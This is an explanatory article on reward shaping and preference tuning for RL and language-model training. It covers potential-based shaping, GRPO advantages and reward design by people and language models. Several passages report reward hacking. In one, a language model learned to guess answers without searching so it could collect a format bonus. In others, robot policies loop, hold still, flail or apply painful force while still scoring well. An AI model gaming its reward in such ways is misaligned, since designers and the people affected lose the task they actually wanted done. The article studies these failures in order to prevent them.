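# Reward shaping and preference tuning: how they compare and combine in training

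## Two ways to tell a model what to do

People who train machine learning systems have two main ways to tell a system what they want. They can write a formula or program that scores behaviour, and train the system to score higher. Or they can compare samples of behaviour, judge which are better, and train the system on those judgements, which is called preference tuning. Reward shaping means adding terms to a written score, or transforming it, so that the system learns faster or more steadily. Both techniques were developed in robotics, games and simulated control, and both are now used to train the language models behind chat assistants.

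Suppose a user asks an assistant for a good summary of a long document in at most 300 words. A program can check the length exactly, with very little computation. But only a reader can judge which of two summaries is better, and the reader may find it hard to explain why.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a score. The RLHF Book (the short name of Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in print since July 2026) introduces it with the example of a thermostat learning to hold a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the room temperature, which is the state, and turns the heater on or off, which is the action. The room warms or cools, and the thermostat receives a reward: 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target, 0 if not. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each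 state. At the start, the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training changes the policy to increase the reward, until it becomes a sensible rule such as "on below 70, off otherwise".

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later ones counting for less:

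$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the room is at 65°F and the heater adds one degree per step, four steps with the heater on bring rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the return over those steps is 0.81 + 0.73, or about 1.54. Four steps with the heater off bring no reward. With γ at 0, the two actions look equally good at 65°F because neither brings an immediate reward, so the thermostat has no reason to start heating. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to the field, Barto describes the agent as becoming more far-sighted as γ approaches 1.

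### From the thermostat to the language model

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. If asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with more questions about capitals. The usual fix is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models write example answers, and training on them, still by next-token prediction, makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. For the summary task, the examples would be documents paired with good summaries of 300 words or fewer. SFT helps a lot, but it only gives the model answers to imitate. The examples don't show which of two passable summaries is better or what a summary should avoid.

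Reinforcement learning can supply that information. The policy is now the language model, and the starting state is a prompt from a training set. The model writes an answer, and the whole answer earns one reward. The RLHF Book explains that this problem is much simpler than the thermostat's. The answer does not lead to a new state, since the next prompt comes from the dataset whatever the model wrote. Implementations also usually set γ to 1, so later tokens are not discounted. Some algorithms still treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, but many implementations treat the entire answer as a single action. Tasks with several turns are closer to the thermostat's long chain of steps.

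The starting point differs too. The thermostat knows nothing at first, whereas a language model arrives with a great many abilities that careless training can damage. The standard objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began:

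$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the answer's reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Lambert observes that many projects that train models to reason no longer use this penalty.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward r is the output of a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of answers to give each answer a numerical score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes r, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution, running a test on code or counting words. Lambert notes that the algorithms that turn rewards into changes in the model are the same in both cases. This lets researchers compare the two signals fairly and mix them.

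GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that became popular with the training of reasoning models, shows how such a change comes about. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of G answers, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO then gives every answer an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

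The update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far one round of updates can push those probabilities. Suppose the model writes four summaries and only one stays within 300 words, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the short summary an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second large network to predict at each token how well the answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead of that network.

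GRPO is simple, but as *FIPO* (2026) points out, it gives every token in an answer the same credit, whether or not the token affected the result. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division for that reason, though he adds that a rare success on a hard prompt may be the most useful for training. When all the answers in a group pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the model then learns nothing from the prompt, apart from the effect of the KL term.

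### Stating a goal, helping with it, inferring it

All of these procedures assume that someone has supplied a reward. Writers on the subject often conflate three jobs: stating a goal, helping a learner towards a goal already stated, and inferring a goal from people's judgements.

Reward design tells a model what to do by stating the goal. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Sutton and Barto, gives several simple examples. A robot in a maze loses a point for every step until it escapes, and a chess program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The chapter advises against rewarding the chess program for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might find a way to capture pieces and still lose. On this view, a reward should specify what the designer wants and leave the learner to discover how to achieve it. For the summary,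 a check that gives 1 at or under 300 words and 0 above is a designed reward. It captures the length limit perfectly but fails as a statement of the whole task, since an empty page gets full marks.

Under the chess rule, a beginner may play for a very long time before it wins a game by accident, and until then its rewards contain little to learn from. Reward shaping, in the strict sense, addresses this by adding a term F to the existing reward r for states that seem to lie on the way to the goal, so that the learner trains on r + F. The added term can displace the goal, as in an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where a football-playing agent earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identified the form of F that avoids this problem,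 a discounted change in a score attached to each state. Some writers use "shaping" only for harmless additions. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), for example, defines it as modifying an existing reward function without changing the best policy.

The summary task can run into the same difficulty as chess. Suppose the model writes four drafts of 610, 540, 450 and 380 words. The length check gives each of them 0, so GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from. A designer might add partial credit that falls evenly from 1 at 300 words to 0 at 600. The drafts now score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.73, so the updates favour the shorter ones and the model can learn to meet the limit more easily. The designer's goal is unchanged, because full marks still go only to summaries within the limit.

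However, extra terms in a reward are not always shaping. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also describes a robot arm that earns 1 for each object it picks up and places, minus a small amount for jerky motion. If the operators value smooth motion, the penalty is part of the goal, and a policy that gives up a little speed for smoothness is what they want. If they care only about the number of objects, and added the penalty because they thought smooth arms learn faster, it is an attempt at shaping and might distort the goal. The formula is the same in both cases, so whether the extra term is shaping depends on whether the designer wants it for its own sake.

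The literature uses "reward shaping" more loosely than this. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates the true reward from the designed one that the learner trains on, and calls its general framework for producing the designed one "online reward shaping". *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses the term more carefully. Its generated rewards can include terms such as penalties for stagnation, and the paper declines to call them potential-based shaping because nothing restricts them to the form that leaves the best policies unchanged.

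Preference tuning starts without a written goal, and perhaps nobody could write one. The RLHF Book traces RLHF to problems of this kind, where people's preferences are difficult to put into words. A reader can choose between two summaries without defining a good summary. The training procedure infers what readers favour from many such choices, either by fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning against it, or by adjusting the policy directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). The designer still decides who judges, what they compare and what instructions they receive. The inferred goal is only an estimate. A word count is always correct, but a reward model approximates the readers' judgments and may be wrong about summaries unlike those they compared.

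Papers on language models also use "shaping" in another sense. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean transforming a reward model's score before it is used in reinforcement learning. Simple versions clip or rescale the score. The paper's own method subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An answer that ties with the reference gets 0.5, one that beats it by 2 points gets 0.88, and one that beats it by 6 gets just under 1, so a policy gains very little by raising an already high score. This is meant to protect against reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the designer wanted. The goal comes from human comparisons and an engineer chooses the transformation, so this is shaping applied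 to the product of preference tuning. The transformation isn't guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. When the objective includes a KL penalty, flattening the high scores changes how far a policy can move from the reference model before the penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

### The designer's question

For the summary, it seems natural at first to have a program measure length and readers judge the rest. If the designer left length to the readers as well, they would have to count words, and their preference for one summary over another would not show that the rejected one was 310 words long. If she instead used a formula for quality, such as the share of the document's key terms that appear in the summary, she would probably get summaries stuffed with key terms.

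Using both signals on one model is harder. A designer who adds the two scores together has to decide how much extra quality would make up for an overrun of twenty words, and if no amount would, a plain sum is unsuitable. If she applies the signals one after the other, the later stage may undo some of what the model learned in the earlier one. Developers have chosen different sequences, as the RLHF Book records. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) with SFT and finished with RLHF. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 (2024) with SFT, then on roughly a million preference pairs, and finally with RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. For R1 (2025), DeepSeek ran large-scale RLVR much earlier, and ended with a round that combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences. Anyone training such an assistant therefore has to decide which signal to use for each part of its behaviour,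 and in what order to apply them.

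## Adding rewards that speed learning without changing the goal

A reward is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a form common in robotics, in which the learner earns 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 for every other step. Such a reward is easy to write and leaves little room for misunderstanding. But the learner has little to guide it until it first succeeds by chance, and even then it has to work out which of its actions mattered.

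The time a learner needs to reach a goal by chance depends on the task. A learner that steps forward or back at random gets through a corridor of four cells in roughly ten steps, and through one of a hundred cells in roughly 10,000. If every wrong step sends it back to the start, it needs about two million steps to make twenty correct ones in a row. Large systems can therefore need a great deal of experience. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites OpenAI Five, which needed 180 years' worth of games of the video game Dota 2 for each day of training.

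The obvious way to speed learning is to reward progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright and, at the same time, ride it to a point 1,000 metres away. They added a reasonable-looking shaping reward to help with the ride, but as Behboudian and colleagues recount, the agent rode in a loop and collected the bonus repeatedly. A loop takes the bicycle away from the goal as much as towards it, so the agent can only have gained reward because it earned more by riding towards the goal than it lost by riding away.

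### A corridor with a bonus

The same mistake can occur in a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The learner starts in cell 0 and earns 1 on entering cell 3, which ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, walking straight there takes three steps and is worth 0.81. If the designer adds 0.5 for every step forward, walking to the goal is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 2.17. But pacing between cells 0 and 1 forever earns the 0.5 on every second move, which is worth more, at 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 2.63.

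A smaller bonus, such as 0.25 per forward step, would have been safe, because the learner would still do best by walking to the goal. However, the safe size depends on the layout and the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99, the learner would earn more reward by turning back just before the goal and pacing there, even if the bonus were only 0.03. A designer can calculate the safe size for a corridor, but usually not for a task like riding a bicycle.

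Ng and colleagues found a form of bonus that needs no such calculation. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state looks. A move from s to the next state s' then earns

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. Moving to a more promising state earns something, and moving back costs something. To see why the bonuses cannot change the goal, add up the first two of them with their discounts:

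$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of the middle state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and disappears. The same happens at every later step, so after T steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero in an episode that never ends. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The same argument works from any state, so the value of an action a in state s becomes Q(s,a) − Φ(s), where Q(s,a) is the return from taking a and acting as well as possible afterwards. Φ(s) doesn't depend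 on the action, so the best action in each state stays the same.

In the corridor, let Φ be 0.5 times the cell number, and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now earns 0.45, and the step back earns −0.5, or −0.45 after discounting, so each round trip is worth exactly 0. The three steps to the goal earn 0.45, 0.4 and 0. The last step earns 0 because subtracting cell 2's potential of 1 cancels the reward of 1 for arriving. After discounting, the return is 0.45 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.81, the same as without shaping.

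| Behaviour | Goal reward only | Bonus of 0.5 per forward step | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing between cells 0 and 1 | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |
| Walking to the goal | 0.81 | 2.17 | 0.81 |

The bonus should reward a change in potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which adds the value of Φ itself at each step. In the corridor, a learner standing still in cell 2 would receive 1 per step under direct shaping. Over an endless episode, that is worth 10 after discounting, far more than reaching the goal.

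Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing more about the task, only two changes to the reward are sure to be safe: adding a potential-based term and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. Any other change may make a worse policy look best. The bonus of 0.25, for example, is safe only for someone who knows the corridor and the discount factor. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not potential-based.

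### Where the guarantee can fail

According to Müller and Kudenko, Grześ showed in 2017 that tasks with finite episodes keep their best policies only if all terminal states have zero potential. Suppose cell 0 has a trapdoor that ends the episode without reward, and the designer gives the trapdoor a potential of 1. Stepping into it is then worth 0.9, more than the 0.81 for walking to the goal.

A published test of the theorem shows, perhaps by accident, why the final state should have zero potential. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) tried four potentials on a three-state task where finishing is worth 0.9 and each refusal to move gives a reward of −0.1. The best policy stayed the same under all four, though some potentials were up to twenty times as large as the reward. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of 0.71.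 The theorem gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if the final state has zero potential. To get 0.71, the final state must keep its potential of 1, which adds 0.81. This happened not to change the best policy, but a potential of −3 on the final state alone would have, because finishing would have been worth −1.53 and never moving is worth −1.

Potentials may change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the best policies are safe if each state's potential is read at the moment of arrival:

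$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

The intermediate terms in the sum still cancel, because the number added on arriving in a state is the number subtracted on leaving it. A designer can therefore improve the potential during training. Müller and Kudenko do this with a potential learned from a vision-language model's judgements, and they recompute the bonuses for all stored experience whenever the potential changes.

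Letting the potential depend on the action as well as the state is riskier, because the subtracted amount then differs between actions and can change which one looks best. The learner has to add the potential back before choosing an action. Behboudian and colleagues found that a published method got this step wrong. The method turned any advice, such as "reward moves to the right", into a potential over states and actions that it learned during training. Its inventors claimed that the learner could ignore the correction if every potential started at zero. But the amount to add back at any later time is the current potential, which is no longer zero, so bad advice can leave the learner with a worse policy. The original experiments missed the problem because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but with it good advice no longer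 sped up learning. Their own alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the choice of actions towards the advice early in training, then reduces that bias to zero.

### What decides the speed

The theorem compares the final worth of policies, but doesn't address how quickly a learner finds the best one. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains much of shaping's effect on speed. Many learners keep a running estimate of Q for each state and action, which must start from an initial guess. Wiewiora proved that a learner trained with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without bonuses whose initial guesses are higher by Φ(s). The two learners behave identically under a broad class of rules for choosing actions. In the corridor, the shaping above is equivalent to starting an ordinary learner with guesses of about 0.5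 for cell 1 and about 1 for cell 2.

On this account, shaping gives the learner an estimate of how good each state is, and it works better when the estimate is more accurate. The best estimate is the true value of each cell, which is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 2. With those potentials, every step towards the goal earns 0 and every step back earns less than 0, so the learner can find its way by looking one step ahead. Ng and colleagues suggested building potentials from the distance to the goal or from subgoals already reached, which roughly approximate the true values.

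A good potential can help a great deal. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o split robot tasks into subtasks and write code that measured progress through them, then used this measure as the potential. On two hard simulated tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, their learner succeeded nearly every time, while the methods they compared it with stayed below 15%. The potential may not account for all of this gain, because their policy also received a description of the current subtask.

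A poor potential can only slow learning, according to Hounwanou and colleagues. If the corridor's potential falls by 0.5 per cell instead of rising, the first two steps forward earn −0.45 and −0.4, and the learner has to get past both before it finds the large reward at the end. The return for walking there is still 0.81. But training budgets are finite, and a learner that is slow enough will never reach the optimal policy, even though the theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change it.

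Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, studied language reward shaping, in which a model compares the agent's behaviour with written instructions and rewards a match. They show that such rewards can take a potential-based form, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. But these models also reward partial matches, such as the right action on the wrong object or the right steps in the wrong order. Their theorem, for a common type of learner, relates the pull towards successful policies to the gap in return between those policies and partly matching ones. False rewards for partial matches weaken that pull by narrowing the gap.

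Huang and colleagues tested this in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, using instructions from players' forums. They trained one reward model on 5,000 annotated clips and simulated another so they could decide exactly which matches to reward. The shaping helped a basic learner that struggled to get through the rooms without it. But agents with language rewards learned more slowly than one that instead earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They conclude that earlier successes owed much to weak baselines. Their evidence comes from a single game, but it suggests that a shaping method should have to beat a learner that explores well.

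### Shaping a language model's answer

For a language model that writes one answer per prompt, the theorem has an awkward consequence. With the usual γ of 1 and zero potential for the finished answer, the bonuses along the way add up to −Φ(x), where x is the prompt, and the shaped return of answer y is

$$r(x,y) - \Phi(x)$$

This holds for every answer to the prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which has shifted by the same amount, and the shift leaves the standard deviation alone. The advantages therefore come out exactly as they would have without shaping. (For the same reason, preferences between whole answers to one prompt cannot reveal such a term.)

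So shaping of this kind can help only if the algorithm gives different steps different credit. Suppose a model is writing a three-step proof, and Φ is the chance of completing it from the current point. Φ is 0.5 at the prompt, rises to 0.6 after the first step and drops to 0.1 after a blunder in the second, and the proof then fails. The shaping rewards for the three steps are 0.1, −0.5 and −0.1, so the blunder gets the largest penalty. They sum to −0.5, and GRPO would apply the resulting advantage equally to all three steps.

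*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that this uniform credit is justified for single-turn tasks where the rewards in a group initially vary widely, but inadequate for long chains of reasoning. However, *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO assigns some step-level credit when answers in a group begin with the same words. If three answers share an opening and only one succeeds, the opening's probability is pushed up once and down twice, while each continuation is pushed only by its own answer's result. The paper reports that such overlaps are common in practice.

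Researchers have several ways to assign credit to individual parts of a model's reasoning. A process reward model scores each step, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats such models as a way of dividing the final reward among the steps. These models usually need expensive labels for individual steps. GRPO-VPS, a method listed in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), instead tracks how probable the correct answer is at the end of each segment of reasoning. The change in that probability across a segment works much like a difference in potential in reward shaping.

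In formal mathematics, a program can judge each step of a proof. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used the proof assistant Lean, which checks each step (or tactic) and reports where the first error occurs. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error scored −0.05 and those from the error onwards scored −0.1. In a successful proof, every tactic scored 1. They subtracted the group's average success from these scores and added the result to GRPO's usual advantage, but only at each tactic's first token, which normally names the tactic.

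On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, Kim and Yun counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts passed. Training on outcomes alone improved one prover by 1.2 points over its starting score of 56.7%, and adding the tactic scores raised the gain to 2.5 points. Tactic scores alone gained almost nothing. Spreading each tactic's credit over all its tokens lost more than half of the combined method's gain. On ProofNet, a second benchmark, neither outcome training nor the combination beat the starting model at 64 attempts, and with another prover the combination was only 0.4 points ahead of outcome training on MiniF2F. Step-level credit seems to help modestly here. Kim and Yun describe their scheme as an approximation to potential-based shaping. Its fixed scores don't cancel along a proof as exact differences in potential would, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

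Developers can also deal with sparse rewards by choosing prompts that the model sometimes solves. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe training an open model at Amazon in eight stages. The stages for general tool use and for coding agents used only a pass-or-fail reward at the end of each task, with no step-level shaping. For the stage that taught the model to answer questions by searching the web, they ran the current model eight times on each candidate question. It failed every time on 15.5% of the questions and succeeded every time on 31.4%. They kept only questions it answered correctly one to three times, so that training would start with some successes to learn from.

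### Partial credit and the group's standard deviation

The partial credit for summaries that come close to the length limit is a different kind of addition because it scores finished answers. GRPO's subtraction therefore doesn't cancel it, but the theorem also doesn't guarantee that it leaves the goal unchanged. The designer has to check by other means that it doesn't pull the model away from the goal. Chang and colleagues had this problem in their search stage, where they added a bonus for putting the final answer in the required box. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so they removed it.

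They also found a problem with the size of partial credit. A language model graded the search answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit for partly correct lists and descriptions. Suppose k answers in a group of G succeed, and their reward is higher than that of the others by a gap Δ. In GRPO's advantage, both the distance from the group mean and the standard deviation that divides it are proportional to Δ, so Δ cancels, and each success gets

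$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-k)(G-1)}{kG}}$$

For a lone success in a group of 16, this is +3.75, whether the gap is 1.0 for a full solution or 0.1 for a slightly better partial answer. (The formula uses the sample standard deviation. With the population version, used for the four summaries earlier, the figure would be 3.87.) In a group with eight successes, each gets only about 0.97. Making partial credit small does not reduce its influence in groups where it is the only difference. Its size matters only when partial and full successes appear in the same group.

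Noise makes this worse because the grader did not always give the same answer the same score. Lone successes were also common, since many of the chosen questions were hard. A chance difference of 0.1 in one grade could therefore change the model as much as a genuine solution. Chang and colleagues dropped the division and only subtracted the mean. A lone success then gets an advantage of 0.94 when the gap is 1.0, and 0.094 when it is 0.1.

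They tested the change by training two runs that differed only in this setting. The run without the division scored higher on held-out questions at every matched evaluation, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8 against 49.7 to 58.7 for the standard run. The standard run's choices also became random more quickly, without a gain in accuracy. This is only one pair of runs on one task, and it does not establish that grading noise caused the difference, because dropping the division also removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to prompts with very few or very many successes. Whatever the cause, a designer who relies on partial credit from a noisy grader has reason to try dropping the division.

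## Writing a reward in practice and how it goes wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the goal already defined by a reward, but somebody has to write that reward first. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most research uses benchmarks with a reward supplied, so many researchers never have to write one. In a real application, the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

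People who write a reward usually work in a loop. They propose one, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, and revise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from a team at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, states the problem as a search for the best reward R*:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\,]$$

Here R is a candidate reward, 𝒜_M(R) is the policy that training on R produces in environment M, and F is the designer's own measure of how well that policy does the job. F and R can differ. For a robot that has to grasp objects, F might be the share of objects it picks up, while R also rewards moving the gripper closer and making contact. As the formula shows, the designer has to train at least one policy on a reward to find out how good it is, so the loop takes a lot of compute.

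### What a designed reward looks like

In robotics, a designed reward is usually a weighted sum of measured features:

$$r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

The standard reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot, also includes a bonus for each timestep it stays up. The walking reward in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, instead multiplies scores for upright posture, for moving at about one metre per second and for low effort. A score near zero on any one feature then removes most of the reward, whereas in a sum the robot could make up for bad posture with speed.

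For a language model, the main term in the reward is usually a check on the finished answer. On a maths problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. On a programming problem, it runs unit tests, which give the model's code set inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Designers often add smaller terms for format and length. A maths reward might give 1 for a correct answer, 0.2 for putting the answer in the required box, and up to 0.3 for brevity.

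The designer has to choose the numbers in all of these rewards. She rarely has a principled way to decide that brevity should have a weight of 0.3, so she tries a value and looks at the results.

### Tuning by trial and error

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers choose these numbers by reviewing 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. For ten of the papers, they tried to establish the complete reward function and task description, usually by writing to the researchers. They found that trial-and-error design was pervasive.

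Knox and colleagues object to watching a policy and then changing the statement of the goal until a particular learner scores well. They accept changes that use what the designer sees to measure the outcome better, for example after she notices that the reward doesn't account for scraped kerbs. They also accept tuning a shaping term that is kept apart from the true reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) lists two dangers of the practice they object to in its subtitle, as overfitting and invalid task specifications. A designer overfits a reward when she tunes it to the quirks of one learning algorithm. If she later switches to a better algorithm, the reward may no longer produce the behaviour she wanted.

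The temptation to add shaping is strong in driving, because a good drive involves progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, comfort and effects on other road users, and much of its value becomes clear only at the end. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers had put shaping into the reward, and two more arguably had. The shaping rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. These are hints about how to drive, and each is sometimes wrong. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

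They used this review to derive eight checks for a reward, most of which require no training. One is to take two drives that everyone would rank the same way and see whether the reward ranks them that way too. Another is to look for important outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice. Most of the published rewards failed each of the first three checks, which cover unsafe shaping, disagreement with human rankings and tolerance of risk. The figure of 13 depends partly on the researchers' judgement, because they had to decide which terms counted as shaping.

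### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this work. Eureka (Ma et al., 2024) prompts a model with the task description and the simulator's source code to write several reward functions in Python. It trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy did best, and shows the model how each term of that reward changed during training. The model then writes a new batch.

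*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round from an actual run, in which a robot arm had to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed the checks on their code. The best and worst were both plausible programs, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst produced one that never succeeded.

Many variants of Eureka followed, but each used its own tasks, models and training budgets, so it was hard to tell which was best. The Anthropic and Edinburgh team rebuilt 14 methods in a common benchmark called BIRD and compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. REvolve, which evolves a population of rewards instead of refining a single best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other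 method consistently beat the rest.

The team then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Four clearly helped, and all were simple:

- saving the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version;
- summarising the feedback given to the model;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- showing the model its last four turns of work.

Most of the other choices had small or uncertain effects, including several that the team itself had proposed. A recipe that combined a few simple choices outranked all six published methods, and still did so when the team excluded the tasks used to develop it.

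Further rounds of revision seem to do less than one might expect. Most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. The team also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's hand-written one, using a distance that ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the hand-written one did not produce better policies. The loop finds rewards that train well, but they need not resemble the reward an expert would write.

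#### High scores and strange behaviour

A policy can also score well in a way that nobody wanted. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two members of the research team watched 257 short clips of trained policies and rated whether each policy had completed its task and, for most tasks, whether it had done so naturally. Their completion ratings tracked the benchmark score closely on simple manipulation tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was 0.36 on tasks where a robot helps a person, such as scratching an itch, and 0.26 on humanoid tasks.

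The humanoid had to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly. This doesn't show that high-scoring policies move more strangely than low-scoring ones, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoid clips were the lowest possible, whatever the score. Two policies that the team wrote by hand provide stronger evidence. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, yet both earned comparable reward. The reference reward therefore doesn't require anything people would call walking or crawling, even though it multiplies its terms.

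On the itch-scratching task, one policy scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force isn't visible in video, which is a problem for methods that replace the benchmark score with a vision-language model's rating of the footage. On low-scoring policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human raters' were. On high-scoring policies, the model's average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the humans' stayed near 0.23. Both human raters had co-written the paper and knew the study's purpose, but they didn't know which method had produced each clip. A larger panel might judge naturalness differently, but its verdict on hopping backwards would hardly change.

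#### How often generated rewards fail

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted failures on 20 tasks for simulated robot hands. Of the rewards that Eureka generated, 21.2% gave the learner no useful signal, so reward and success both stayed near zero. Another 10.4% led the policy to earn high reward while failing the task. For URDP, a more recent method, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. These rates need independent confirmation, because Yang and colleagues were presenting their own method and counted failures only in the two they wanted to improve on.

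Their examples show that a bad reward term can look reasonable. For lifting a pot with two hands, a model rewarded the pot's upward speed, but speed changes too abruptly during contact for the learner to use it. For opening a pair of scissors, a model rewarded how far open they were at each step. The policy held them slightly open and collected reward until the episode ended, much as a learner in the corridor would stand still in cell 2 if it were rewarded for being there.

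*When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes the same error in a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Other rewards failed because the model had misread the interface and confused one action with another. On this task, rewards written in a single attempt gave an average success rate of 58%, with a standard deviation of 47 points because the results split into two very different outcomes. Training repeatedly on one reward gave nearly the same result each time, so almost all the variation came from which reward the model wrote.

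On some tasks, the agent did better without a generated reward. In a small room with a lava barrier, it succeeded 64% of the time with the plain sparse reward and 38% of the time with a generated one. A designer can catch such cases only by also training on the unshaped reward.

#### Catching a bad reward early

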